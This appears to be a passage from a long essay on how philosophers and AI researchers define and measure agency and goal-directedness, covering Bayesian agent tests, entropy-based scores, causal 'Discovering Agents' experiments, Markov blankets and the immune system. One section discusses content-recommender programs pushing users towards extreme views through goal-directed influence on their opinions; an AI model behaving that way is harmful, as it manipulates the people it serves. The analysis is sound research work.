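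The observer also supplies the prior probabilities. If she had initially thought that the robot in the maze had only a 1% chance of being an agent, the same ten moves would have raised this to about 65%. Choosing how much weight to give each device is harder. One natural rule gives less weight to longer programs. But a program can include a planner, so a device can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra code, which limits how far the evidence can ever favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising slow programs too. Nearly everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty counts the devices' computation but not the agents' planning. They suggest offsetting this by penalising complicated goals more heavily, but the observed behaviour does not determine how heavy that penalty should be.

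Finally, the observer needs a model of the environment, since she cannot tell which move leads to the red balloon without a map of the maze. Orseau and colleagues accept all this and call the result a subjective probability. Two observers who agree on the candidates, the priors and the model will get the same answer. But they cannot derive those choices from Dennett's claim that the stance's success is an objective fact.

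### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than the assumption that it chooses at random. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, and for a single choice among n options it is:

score = the maximum over β of the average of [log p(d | s) − log(1/n)]

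where p(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s)), summing over all the options d′

Here s is the situation, d is what the system does, and U(d, s) is how well that option serves the goal on average. The number β describes how reliably an imagined agent picks the better options. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always chooses the best option. The formula uses the value of β that best predicts the real system, and the average in the formula is taken over what that system actually does. The imagined agent behaves as randomly as it can while still reaching a given level of success, so this requires as few assumptions as possible about how the system works.

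In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or its right, each equally often. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

1. The imagined agent matches this when β is log 2, or about 0.69.
2. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50.
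3. Random choice would give log(1/2), or about −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does a rock, which has only one option. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location is just as useful for predicting its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

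Comparing behaviour with chance makes the score easier to calculate than Orseau and colleagues' probability, because it doesn't require a list of possible devices. But it drops the part of Dennett's test that was meant to exclude systems with simpler explanations. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly gets the highest score available to it, even though an engineer can easily explain it without goals. The score measures how strongly the behaviour counts against chance, and many non-random systems aren't agents in any interesting sense.

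The highest possible score also grows with the number of choices and options, so a high score may just reflect a long task. The score depends on the task's difficulty too. In another experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid to reach a target beside a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four along each edge, the score for the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More ways of behaving now did well, so doing well was weaker evidence of aiming at the target. When they let an algorithm search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest squares, which a goal narrower than the whole target described better.

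Much again depends on the observer, who has to choose which outcomes the system might care about and may miss the one that matters. She can also choose outcomes that make the result trivial, because any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The observer also has to be able to try out different behaviours in the environment, because a record of what the system did is not enough.

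The result also depends on the conditions she tests. For example, a mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, but the same mouse scores zero if the cheese is on the left and right equally often.

### How finely to describe a goal

Because of choices like these, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They imagine a maze with no cheese, a stone that craves cheese, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and argue that aimless behaviour in these cases is indistinguishable from pursuing the goal. But if every option leads to the same result, the best prediction from the goal is random choice, so the formula gives zero. They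 reply that zero is then also the highest possible score. This is true, but it means only that such a situation provides no evidence either way.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Its behaviour in the maze fits all three goals, which would lead to different behaviour only in other situations, for instance if someone replaced the cheese with bread. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result. If a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the distant one. So a mouse that eats only to survive looks at least as goal-directed towards eating as towards surviving. The score can show that a system is steering towards something without showing what it ultimately wants.

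### Systems that pursue goals badly

Some AI safety researchers object in general to behavioural definitions of agency, which consider only what a system does. A system that plans poorly or runs out of time may pursue its goal so badly that its behaviour fits some other goal at least as well. They also argue that the intentional stance works on people and animals because we already know roughly what they want, and we don't have that knowledge about a large neural network. They prefer a cognitive definition, based on how a system produces its behaviour, for example by choosing among possible plans according to their consequences.

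Dennett answers the first complaint. In *True Believers* he starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require, as the chess player does when the computer blunders. In *Real Patterns* he imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. One uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, the other uses a complicated pattern and expects few, and both can get rich. A goal that a system pursues imperfectly is also a pattern with noise, and it is real as long as someone can profit by betting on it. If the system has too many flaws, the intentional stance no longer gives workable predictions, and Dennett falls back on the design stance.

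Both formal methods follow this advice. Orseau and colleagues' triangle still counted as an agent even though it took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, and β allows for mistakes by MacDermott and colleagues' imagined agent. Rajcic and Søgaard describe another method, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that distinguishes a system that tries and fails from one that isn't trying. It first measures what a system can do, then how fully the system uses those abilities for a given task.

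The objection still holds for systematic mistakes. A mouse that wants cheese but always mistakes left for right will walk away from the cheese every time, just as a mouse that hated cheese would. An observer could explain this by attributing a false belief to the mouse, and Dennett allows false beliefs if there is a good explanation of how they arose. But an observer who can adjust both the beliefs and the goals can make almost any behaviour look rational, as in the lectern example.

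What we know about animals' needs limits these adjustments. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, so an observer can work back from its actions to its beliefs. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. If the model only produces text, it is also unclear which of its contradictory statements shows what it believes.

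Evidence from inside the system could supply the missing information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with a study of the model's internal representations, which makes it possible to judge the model's choices against how it represents its surroundings. Finding that the mouse represented the cheese on the wrong side, for example, would show confusion rather than a hatred of cheese.

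Cognitive definitions also have difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that trains a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using examples from two kinds of training. Someone must first decide which examples count as goal-directed, and it remains unclear how finely to describe a goal. A definition that requires a system to represent its goal explicitly also needs an account of explicit representation, which is unclear even for human brains. Dennett doubts that the pattern in someone's behaviour must have a matching pattern in the brain. He thinks a mind may conform to rules of good reasoning without containing a statement of them, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

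Dennett thinks that we still need to study mechanisms when we use the stance. In *Intentional Systems* he says that a theory that ascribes beliefs takes out a "loan of intelligence", which it must eventually repay by explaining how the system works. A successful prediction from the stance does not show which account of the mechanism is right. This matters most in unfamiliar conditions, where two systems that have behaved alike may start to behave differently. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score may not carry over to such conditions, and suggest changing the environment to see which goals still predict what the system does.

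## Agency as responsiveness to the effects of one's outputs

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets the price it expects to be most profitable is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay that size if the pipe were wider.

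The rock shows why Kenton and colleagues are not satisfied with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. That comparison uses only a system's actual behavior, and the rock behaves exactly as something trying to stop the water would. Kenton and colleagues also object that a system with a single choice between two options already has a very short description, so describing it in terms of a goal can hardly be shorter, even though such a system can still adapt or fail to adapt.

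The definition requires more than responding to circumstances. A thermostat responds to a cold room by turning on the heater. To meet the definition, it would have to respond to a change in what turning on the heater does.

### Causes, interventions and mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues make the idea precise with causal graphs. Each variable in such a graph is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. Changing a variable here means intervening on it, that is, setting its value from outside and overriding its usual causes. Observing a falling barometer helps predict a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so no arrow runs from the barometer to the storm.

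MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from his sprinkler to the greenness of the grass, which shows what watering does but not why he waters. They add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, describing how its causes determine it. The grass's mechanism is the way the grass responds to water, and the sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy. If someone replants the lawn with grass that needs less water, Mr Jones will water less, so an arrow runs from the grass's mechanism to his policy.

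This arrow points the opposite way from the one between the sprinkler and the grass, because the effects of watering help explain the watering. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. Mr Jones knows what water does to grass before he turns on the tap, so nothing travels back in time.

An intervention on an ordinary variable happens once, after the agent has settled on a policy, so the agent can't adapt to it. An intervention on a mechanism lasts, and the agent can find out about it. For example, if an experimenter runs a mouse through the same maze many times, a change to the mechanism applies on every run, and she measures the mouse's policy once that policy has stopped changing.

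### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

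*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. The table shows what a mouse that wants the cheese will do after various interventions, if it has had time to learn about them.

| What the experimenter does | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | What the mouse chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
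| Leaves everything alone | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Leaves the cheese alone but makes the mouse slip 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Gives out cheese half the time wherever the mouse ends up, then changes how often it slips | 50% | 50% | The same as before the ice changed |
| Puts the mouse on the right whatever it chooses, then moves the cheese as in the second row | 10% | 10% | The same as before the cheese moved |

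The mouse's policy changes when the experimenter moves the cheese or changes the ice, so arrows run to the policy from both mechanisms. The mouse ignores the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. It also ignores the cheese's location if its choice doesn't affect its position, so it had been responding to that location because its choice could affect whether it got the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as a utility, meaning something that an agent pursues for its own sake.

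A mouse that always turned right would do the same thing in every row, so the experiments would not identify it as an agent, even if assuming that it wanted cheese had let us predict its behaviour accurately until then.

The general procedure has three steps.

1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and change one of the pair. If the other changes, draw an arrow.
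2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the relevant effects, as in the last two rows of the table. Mark the arrow if the response survives when the possible goal stops affecting anything further, but disappears when the possible decision stops affecting anything.
3. Classify a variable as a decision if a marked arrow runs into its mechanism, and as a utility if a marked arrow runs out of it. Assign variables that marked arrows connect to the same agent.

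The experimenter therefore does not need to know in advance which variable is the decision or what its goal is, but she must include the right variables and be able to change how each one works.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities, and assigns them to the correct agents, under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group that is separate from every other agent's.
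- Every agent makes the best available choice after every intervention.
- An agent with equally good policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the mouse's policy does.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

Real mice do not always choose well. Kenton and colleagues say the procedure can still detect a decision if the changes matter enough to alter the system's behaviour and the system can respond to them. Under these weaker conditions, it may also identify decisions where there are none.

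The fourth assumption, that only agents respond to the effects of their outputs, matters most if we treat the procedure as a definition. The proof shows that the experiments will find systems that respond in this way, but not that we ought to call those systems agents.

### Recommenders, critics and robots

Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to AI systems as a thought experiment and find mistakes in earlier analyses. One mistake concerns programs that recommend content, which may push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Tom Everitt and colleagues had suggested training the program on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks. Their causal graph seemed to show that the program would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

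Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to data about past users, it will reflect how those users' opinions changed in response to recommendations. If people began to react differently, the model would change, and so would the program's policy. On this interpretation, the program is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The original graph was ambiguous because it looks the same wherever the model comes from. Adding the mechanisms shows the difference.

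Another example is the actor-critic method, which trains two components together. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward each action will bring. The procedure finds two agents with different goals, neither of which is to maximize reward, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues also draw a simpler graph that leaves out the critic and shows a single agent seeking reward, and they say both graphs are accurate.

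Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that Kenton and colleagues give no reason for accepting the simpler graph. They propose a test based on causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. A group counts as a collective agent if a faithful simple model represents it as one agent acting rationally. The test lets them treat the actor and critic as a single agent without denying that each is also an agent. They also use the framework to measure how far different voting systems turn a set of voters into a collective agent.

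Jørgensen and colleagues also require a non-trivial agent's behaviour to change in at least some conditions, because anything acts rationally if its goal is equally satisfied whatever happens.

Two further examples involve robots working with people. When a person can override a robot's decisions, the procedure finds that the robot's policy depends on how the person overrides them, because ignoring this would usually lead to worse results. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The robot and the person have the same utility, so the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this failure, which arises because the example breaks their first assumption. They also describe a case where the procedure misses an agent whose choices affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

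### When the adapting happens

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

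Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which outputs to produce. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, and in general the frozen policy is not an agent. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

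Including the creation process also means that the definition covers things nobody would call agents. A hammer qualifies because toolmakers would make different hammers if nails were softer, and the rock in the pipe qualifies if a plumber chose it for its size. The toolmaker and the plumber do all the adapting, and they are agents already. Evolution and machine training are harder cases because no person chooses each response. If a bacterium's steering didn't depend on its metabolism, it might keep swimming towards a sugar that had become poisonous, and only natural selection would correct the mistake, over many generations. The definition then seems to make the lineage the agent, whereas biologists who call bacteria agents mean the individual cell.

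Language models complicate the conclusion about frozen policies. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt through evolution, experience, planning, and learning from others. They put language models in the last group because people can teach them things in the prompt, the text a model receives as input. If someone explains in the prompt that a command now deletes a file instead of saving it, a capable model can choose another command even though its internal settings have not changed since training. Such a model can meet the definition while running, at least for changes it can learn about from its input.

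Any judgment about whether a system is an agent therefore needs to specify a timescale. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making changes that last for different lengths of time and measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to them. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. Saying which changes a system adapts to, and how fast, is more informative than saying only whether it is an agent.

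### Four choices about a thermostat

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which then gives correct or incorrect readings. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If she leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and call a choice of variables a frame.

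Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to agency in general. They adapt the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

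The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the easiest case. Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. In a learning program that uses a neural network, the agent might include the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can depend on which boundary we choose. We could likewise count only the sensor and switch as the thermostat, or include the heater. This argument is weakened because each boundary may pick out a different system. Abel and colleagues recognise the objection and say their case does not rest on boundaries alone.

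One argument, which relies on Kenton and colleagues, is that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. For example, if a model of a thermostat includes its blueprint, the designer's choice explains why the switch works as it does. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermostat itself seems to be the decision-maker.

An earlier experiment supports them. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved simulated creatures that caught some falling blocks and avoided others. Each creature had a network of up to eight on-off units: two sensors, two motors and four internal units. Juel and colleagues measured how far the internal units, rather than the sensors, caused each movement. They expected creatures that evolved with a harder task or only one sensor to show more internal causation than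 a baseline group. When they looked only at direct causes, the creatures with one sensor did show more, but those with the harder task showed less. When they traced the causes back through earlier steps, both groups differed significantly from the baseline. The extent to which an action came from within therefore depended partly on how far back they traced its causes.

Abel and colleagues argue that we can attribute some goal to anything, as with Dennett's lectern. We could say, for example, that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's requirement that goals be useful for prediction.

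Adaptation raises a similar problem. The thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but the rule relating the two never changes. Kenton and colleagues' stricter test requires the rule itself to change when its effects change. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

### Relative or subjective

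Agency, like velocity, depends on the frame of reference but is still a matter of fact. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Similarly, once we have fixed the variables, the timescale and the kind of change that counts, we can test by experiment whether a thermostat adapts.

The comparison fails in other ways. Physicists have a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues give no such rule for agency and identify nothing that all frames agree on. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames, a proof and a method for choosing frames to future work. Choosing what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal also differs from choosing a train or a track as a reference frame,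 because the choice can incorporate the observer's interests.

Still, Abel and colleagues' arguments don't justify calling these choices arbitrary, because a choice can be necessary without every option being equally good. People have to decide where a mountain ends, but some boundaries would be absurd, and the mountain does not depend on anyone's opinion. Observers who use different frames can also agree on more facts than the four arguments imply. Two observers may disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, yet agree that its switch will work the same way after someone rewires the heater.

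Jørgensen and colleagues partly explain how frames relate to one another. On their account, a whole team or program can be described as one agent only if that description preserves the causal relationships in the detailed description. This condition rules out some frames, but it is not a full rule for converting between them, because the modeller still has to choose the detailed description and a standard of rationality.

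Philip Ball takes a more realist view in the response to DiFrisco and Gawne, comparing agency to a phase transition such as freezing. No single molecule freezes, which shows that a property can be objective even if it exists only at a particular level of description. The comparison doesn't establish that agency has anything as definite as a freezing point.

### Markov blankets

We might avoid having to choose a system's boundary by finding it in the system's statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside, and the reverse is also true. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to living things. It divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside,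 and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. A cell that lost its blanket would no longer be distinct from its surroundings.

Their account belongs to the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, a system with a Markov blanket tends on average to reduce a quantity called free energy:

free energy = surprise + error in the system's implicit estimate of what is outside

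Surprise is high when a system is in a state that is improbable for its kind, as when a fish is on dry land. The error can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The system can reduce the error by changing its internal states, which the theory treats as perception, or reduce surprise by changing its active states, which the theory treats as action. The theory calls the two together active inference. "Estimate" is a technical term here, and a fish's body can embody an estimate about water without the fish thinking about water.

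Too many things meet these conditions. Two pendulums hanging from the same movable beam gradually fall into step, and the beam is a Markov blanket between them. Kirchhoff and colleagues admit that the pendulums perform active inference, though nobody would readily call them autonomous, and respond by distinguishing "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. An adaptive system models what would happen if it acted in different ways and selects among these actions. For example, an animal that can't swim keeps away from a riverbank because of what would happen if it fell in. This distinction excludes the pendulums, but it identifies agents by whether their behaviour depends on the consequences they expect, rather than by their Markov blankets. That is close to what Kenton and colleagues test for.

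Defenders of the theory have since made the blanket condition even weaker. When critics objected that some interesting systems lack blankets, *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replied that essentially all sufficiently complex systems have them, in a suitably relaxed sense. *On Bayesian mechanics* likewise holds that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets. This may help a general theory of physical systems, but it means that having a blanket cannot distinguish agents from other physical systems. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) extends the idea to things whose material keeps changing, such as flames and living creatures, and uses blankets to define objects in general.

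It is also unclear whether these boundaries exist independently of a model. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish two uses of a Markov blanket, as a tool for reasoning with a statistical model and as a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that the mathematics supports only the first use, and that the second needs further philosophical premises. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, note that the second use has two versions, one in which blankets are real boundaries and one in which they only approximate them.

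Even some who use the theory accept that the observer must choose which Markov blanket to treat as the boundary. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* calls the boundaries of blankets "essentially relative and variable", since an organism contains countless nested blankets. Abel and colleagues accordingly list a Markov blanket as one possible way to specify the boundary in a reference frame.

### Agency as a second set of laws

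Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject defining agents from an observer's point of view. They object that predicting a system as if it had goals does not explain how it starts an action, and that the result depends on what kind of agency the observer has in mind. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent-determinism", in which the agent's own laws help determine what happens. This criticism is only partly fair to Kenton and colleagues, who change how a system's surroundings work and do not merely fit a model to its behaviour. But their experiments do not reveal what inside the system makes it adapt.

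Ohmura and colleagues describe a system with two sets of laws. The lower level consists of continuous physical quantities, such as the states of nerve cells, along with the body and its environment. The upper level contains functions that depend on those quantities, and a sequence of symbols that specifies an equation the functions should satisfy. For two functions X and Y, the equation might be XY = YX, meaning that the order in which the system applies them makes no difference. In simplified form, the system then works as follows:

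- error = left side of the current equation − right side
- next physical state = *p*(current physical state, error)
- next equation = *P*(current equation, other upper-level states)

The lower level adjusts to reduce the error. The rule *P* can replace the equation, which creates a new error and sets the system moving again. Ohmura and colleagues identify *P* with the "I" that initiates an action. They argue that the physical state alone does not determine the next step, because the equation can change independently of that state. They also argue that this violates no physical law.

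They claim that the model meets Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions because the source of action is inside the system and affects the lower level through feedback. But they concede that it is not yet clear how a system could determine *meaningful* goals for itself.

But a real system has to store the equation somewhere. If the equation is a pattern in computer memory or in the brain, it is a physical state, and a complete description of the physics would include it. The two sets of laws would then be a useful way of dividing one physical system into parts. A heating controller could keep two rooms equally warm by day and follow a different rule at night. A clock would change the rule, and feedback would remove the error. The controller seems to have the structure Ohmura and colleagues describe, although few people would call the clock an "I". Their model does not need a boundary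 between the body and its environment, but someone still has to decide which states belong to the upper level.

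## The immune system under each definition

The immune system detects microbes, attacks them and responds faster when they return, yet nobody supposes that it wants anything as a person does. That makes it a hard case for every definition of agency. Immunologists have long described it with words such as "recognition", "learning" and "memory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* (2016, revised January 2026). The entry adds that immunology is becoming part of a wider discussion of agency among philosophers of biology, to which Skewes and Hooker (2009), Arnellos and Moreno (2015) and others have contributed.

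### How the immune system works

Vertebrates have two sets of defences that work together. One of them, innate immunity, relies largely on cells such as macrophages and neutrophils, which swallow microbes and debris. Their receptors bind molecules that many microbes have in common, and an animal inherits the genes for these receptors ready-made. Infections do not change those genes, so a person's neutrophils have the same kinds of receptor throughout life.

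Adaptive immunity relies on white blood cells called B cells and T cells. B cells make antibodies, proteins that each bind to a particular molecular shape. Anything that an antibody binds is called an antigen. Each developing B cell assembles its own antibody genes by joining shorter inherited segments at random. *Longitudinal analysis of drift in the circulating human antibody repertoire* reports that people typically have 39 to 56 segments of one type, 23 to 27 of a second and 6 of a third for the heavy chain, the larger of an antibody's two kinds of chain. These segments allow roughly 10,000 combinations. Enzymes then add random letters of DNA where the segments meet. *AntiRef* reports an estimate of up to 10¹⁸ possible antibodies when both chains are included.

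A body can hold only a small sample of the possible antibodies. *Antibodies and cryptographic hash functions* puts the number of B and T cells in a person at 10¹¹ to 10¹², with 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ distinct receptors among them. Even 10¹⁰ is only one hundred-millionth of the number possible. The sample is still large enough that some B cell will usually bind a new microbe, though often weakly, and the body then improves the fit.

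1. B cells that bind the antigen multiply, and some of them form a germinal centre, a temporary cluster of about 2,000 cells in a lymph node or the spleen.
2. These cells mutate their antibody genes at a rate of about one letter in 1,000 each time they divide. *Immunoglobulins or Antibodies* estimates that this is about a million times the rate of spontaneous mutation in other cells.
3. Cells whose antibodies bind well take up more antigen and display pieces of it to T cells, which signal them to survive and divide. Cells that get too little of this help die.
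4. The survivors go through the cycle again. Some eventually leave as plasma cells, which secrete antibody, or as memory cells, which can respond quickly if the same antigen returns.

*Co-Stimulation of BCR and Toll-Like Receptor 7 Increases Somatic Hypermutation* describes a single mutation that changes one amino acid in a mouse antibody and makes it bind ten times more strongly. But most mutations are harmful or useless, so a successful B cell that kept mutating while it multiplied would soon make its antibody worse.

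*Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025) shows how mice avoid this. The descendants of one B cell can take over a whole germinal centre within days. At the usual mutation rate, only about 18 of the 1,024 cells produced by ten rounds of division would still have the founder's version of the heavy-chain gene. In 12 germinal centres that had each been taken over by a single family of cells, about a third of the family still had it. Pae and colleagues traced this to the cell cycle. Mutation takes place in a resting phase that rapidly dividing cells skip, so they mostly don't mutate until they have finished dividing.

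Random assembly also produces receptors that bind the body's own molecules. The immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed that early in life the body eliminates the cells that carry these receptors, leaving only cells that respond to what is foreign, or "nonself". This explains why patients reject transplanted organs, but the immune system tolerates billions of foreign bacteria in the gut and normally tolerates a fetus. It also routinely responds to the body's own dead and damaged cells. Sometimes it destroys healthy ones, as in type 1 diabetes, where immune cells kill the cells that make insulin.

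The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories that try to improve on Burnet's. Polly Matzinger argued that signs of damage trigger immune responses. Thomas Pradeu and Edgardo Carosella argued that abrupt change triggers them, so the immune system tolerates whatever it meets continuously, foreign or not. None of these theories needs a central controller to direct the response, which emerges from local interactions among many cells.

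### The film of a neutrophil

In the 1950s David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed a human neutrophil through a microscope. *Movie*, Stossel's (1999) note on the footage, describes the cell crawling among red blood cells after *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria. It ignores the red cells, though its leading edge is stiff enough to push them aside, and eventually engulfs a bacterium. The philosopher's question about arms and eyelids applies here too, because the film shows how the cell moves but not whether it is doing something or merely responding to chemistry.

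Ball (2023) writes in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that it is almost impossible to watch the film without seeing a predator and its prey trying to outmanoeuvre each other. The bacterium is probably not trying to escape. Microbiologists class *S. aureus* as non-motile, although it may have some means of spreading, so its zigzags more likely come from the fluid and the jostling cells. The neutrophil, however, does crawl under its own power. Stossel does not know what it is following, but suggests fragments of bacterial protein or C5a, a molecule that forms in the blood after antibodies bind to a microbe.

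Ball accepts that the predator story sounds dangerously anthropomorphic, but sees no obvious reason to attribute purposes to people and not to simpler living things. The definitions offer some possible reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues mention immunity briefly, but the other philosophers and computer scientists who proposed these definitions developed them using different examples, so applying the definitions to immunity goes beyond what they wrote.

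### Reasons

On the standard theory the immune system never acts, because it has no beliefs or desires that could give it a reason. A belief can combine with many different desires to produce different actions. Someone who believes that the pollen count is high may close a window, postpone a run or order more antihistamines for her shop. Immune memory of pollen can contribute to an attack or, if other signals differ, to tolerance, and to very little else. So when the immune system reacts to harmless pollen much as it would to a parasite, as it does in hay fever, this does not show that it has a false belief about pollen.

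A person can bring about an immune response intentionally. If she gets vaccinated to avoid measles, then by Davidson's reasoning she immunises herself, much as the queen kills the king by emptying the vial of poison. The antibodies are an effect of what she did, and her immune system plays the same role as the poison, which nobody thinks acted for a reason.

Some researchers attribute a kind of thought to immune cells. Ciaunica, Shmeleva and Levin argue that cognition depends on computation in every kind of cell, so that we "think with all the cells of our bodies". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view that the organism gives the immune system its cognitive properties, not the reverse. Bennett and Hacker use the term "mereological fallacy" for attributing to a part what is true only of the whole. Even if Ciaunica and colleagues are right, the immune system would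 not be an agent on the standard theory, because immune cells would only be helping a person to think, and the person would be the one with the reasons.

### Guidance by the whole animal

An immune response easily meets Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour. If a virus changes shape so that existing antibodies no longer bind to it, the selection of new B cells can compensate, and the change in the virus does not by itself explain how that happens. But the pupil's response to light also meets the definition, and Frankfurt denied that a person widens her own pupils. She does not guide the germinal centres where her B cells are selected, either. On Steward's view, she does not settle whether she makes antibodies, because she cannot refuse to make them.

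However, the immune response is closer to being an action than the pupil's response is, if the test is how much a process draws on everything else the animal senses and needs. Immune cells and nerves exchange signals. An immune response also uses a lot of energy, which leaves less for growth and reproduction. An infected person feels tired, loses her appetite and goes to bed. Going to bed is her action, and her immune system helps explain it. Still, almost anything she notices can change where she walks, but very little of it can change which antibodies she makes.

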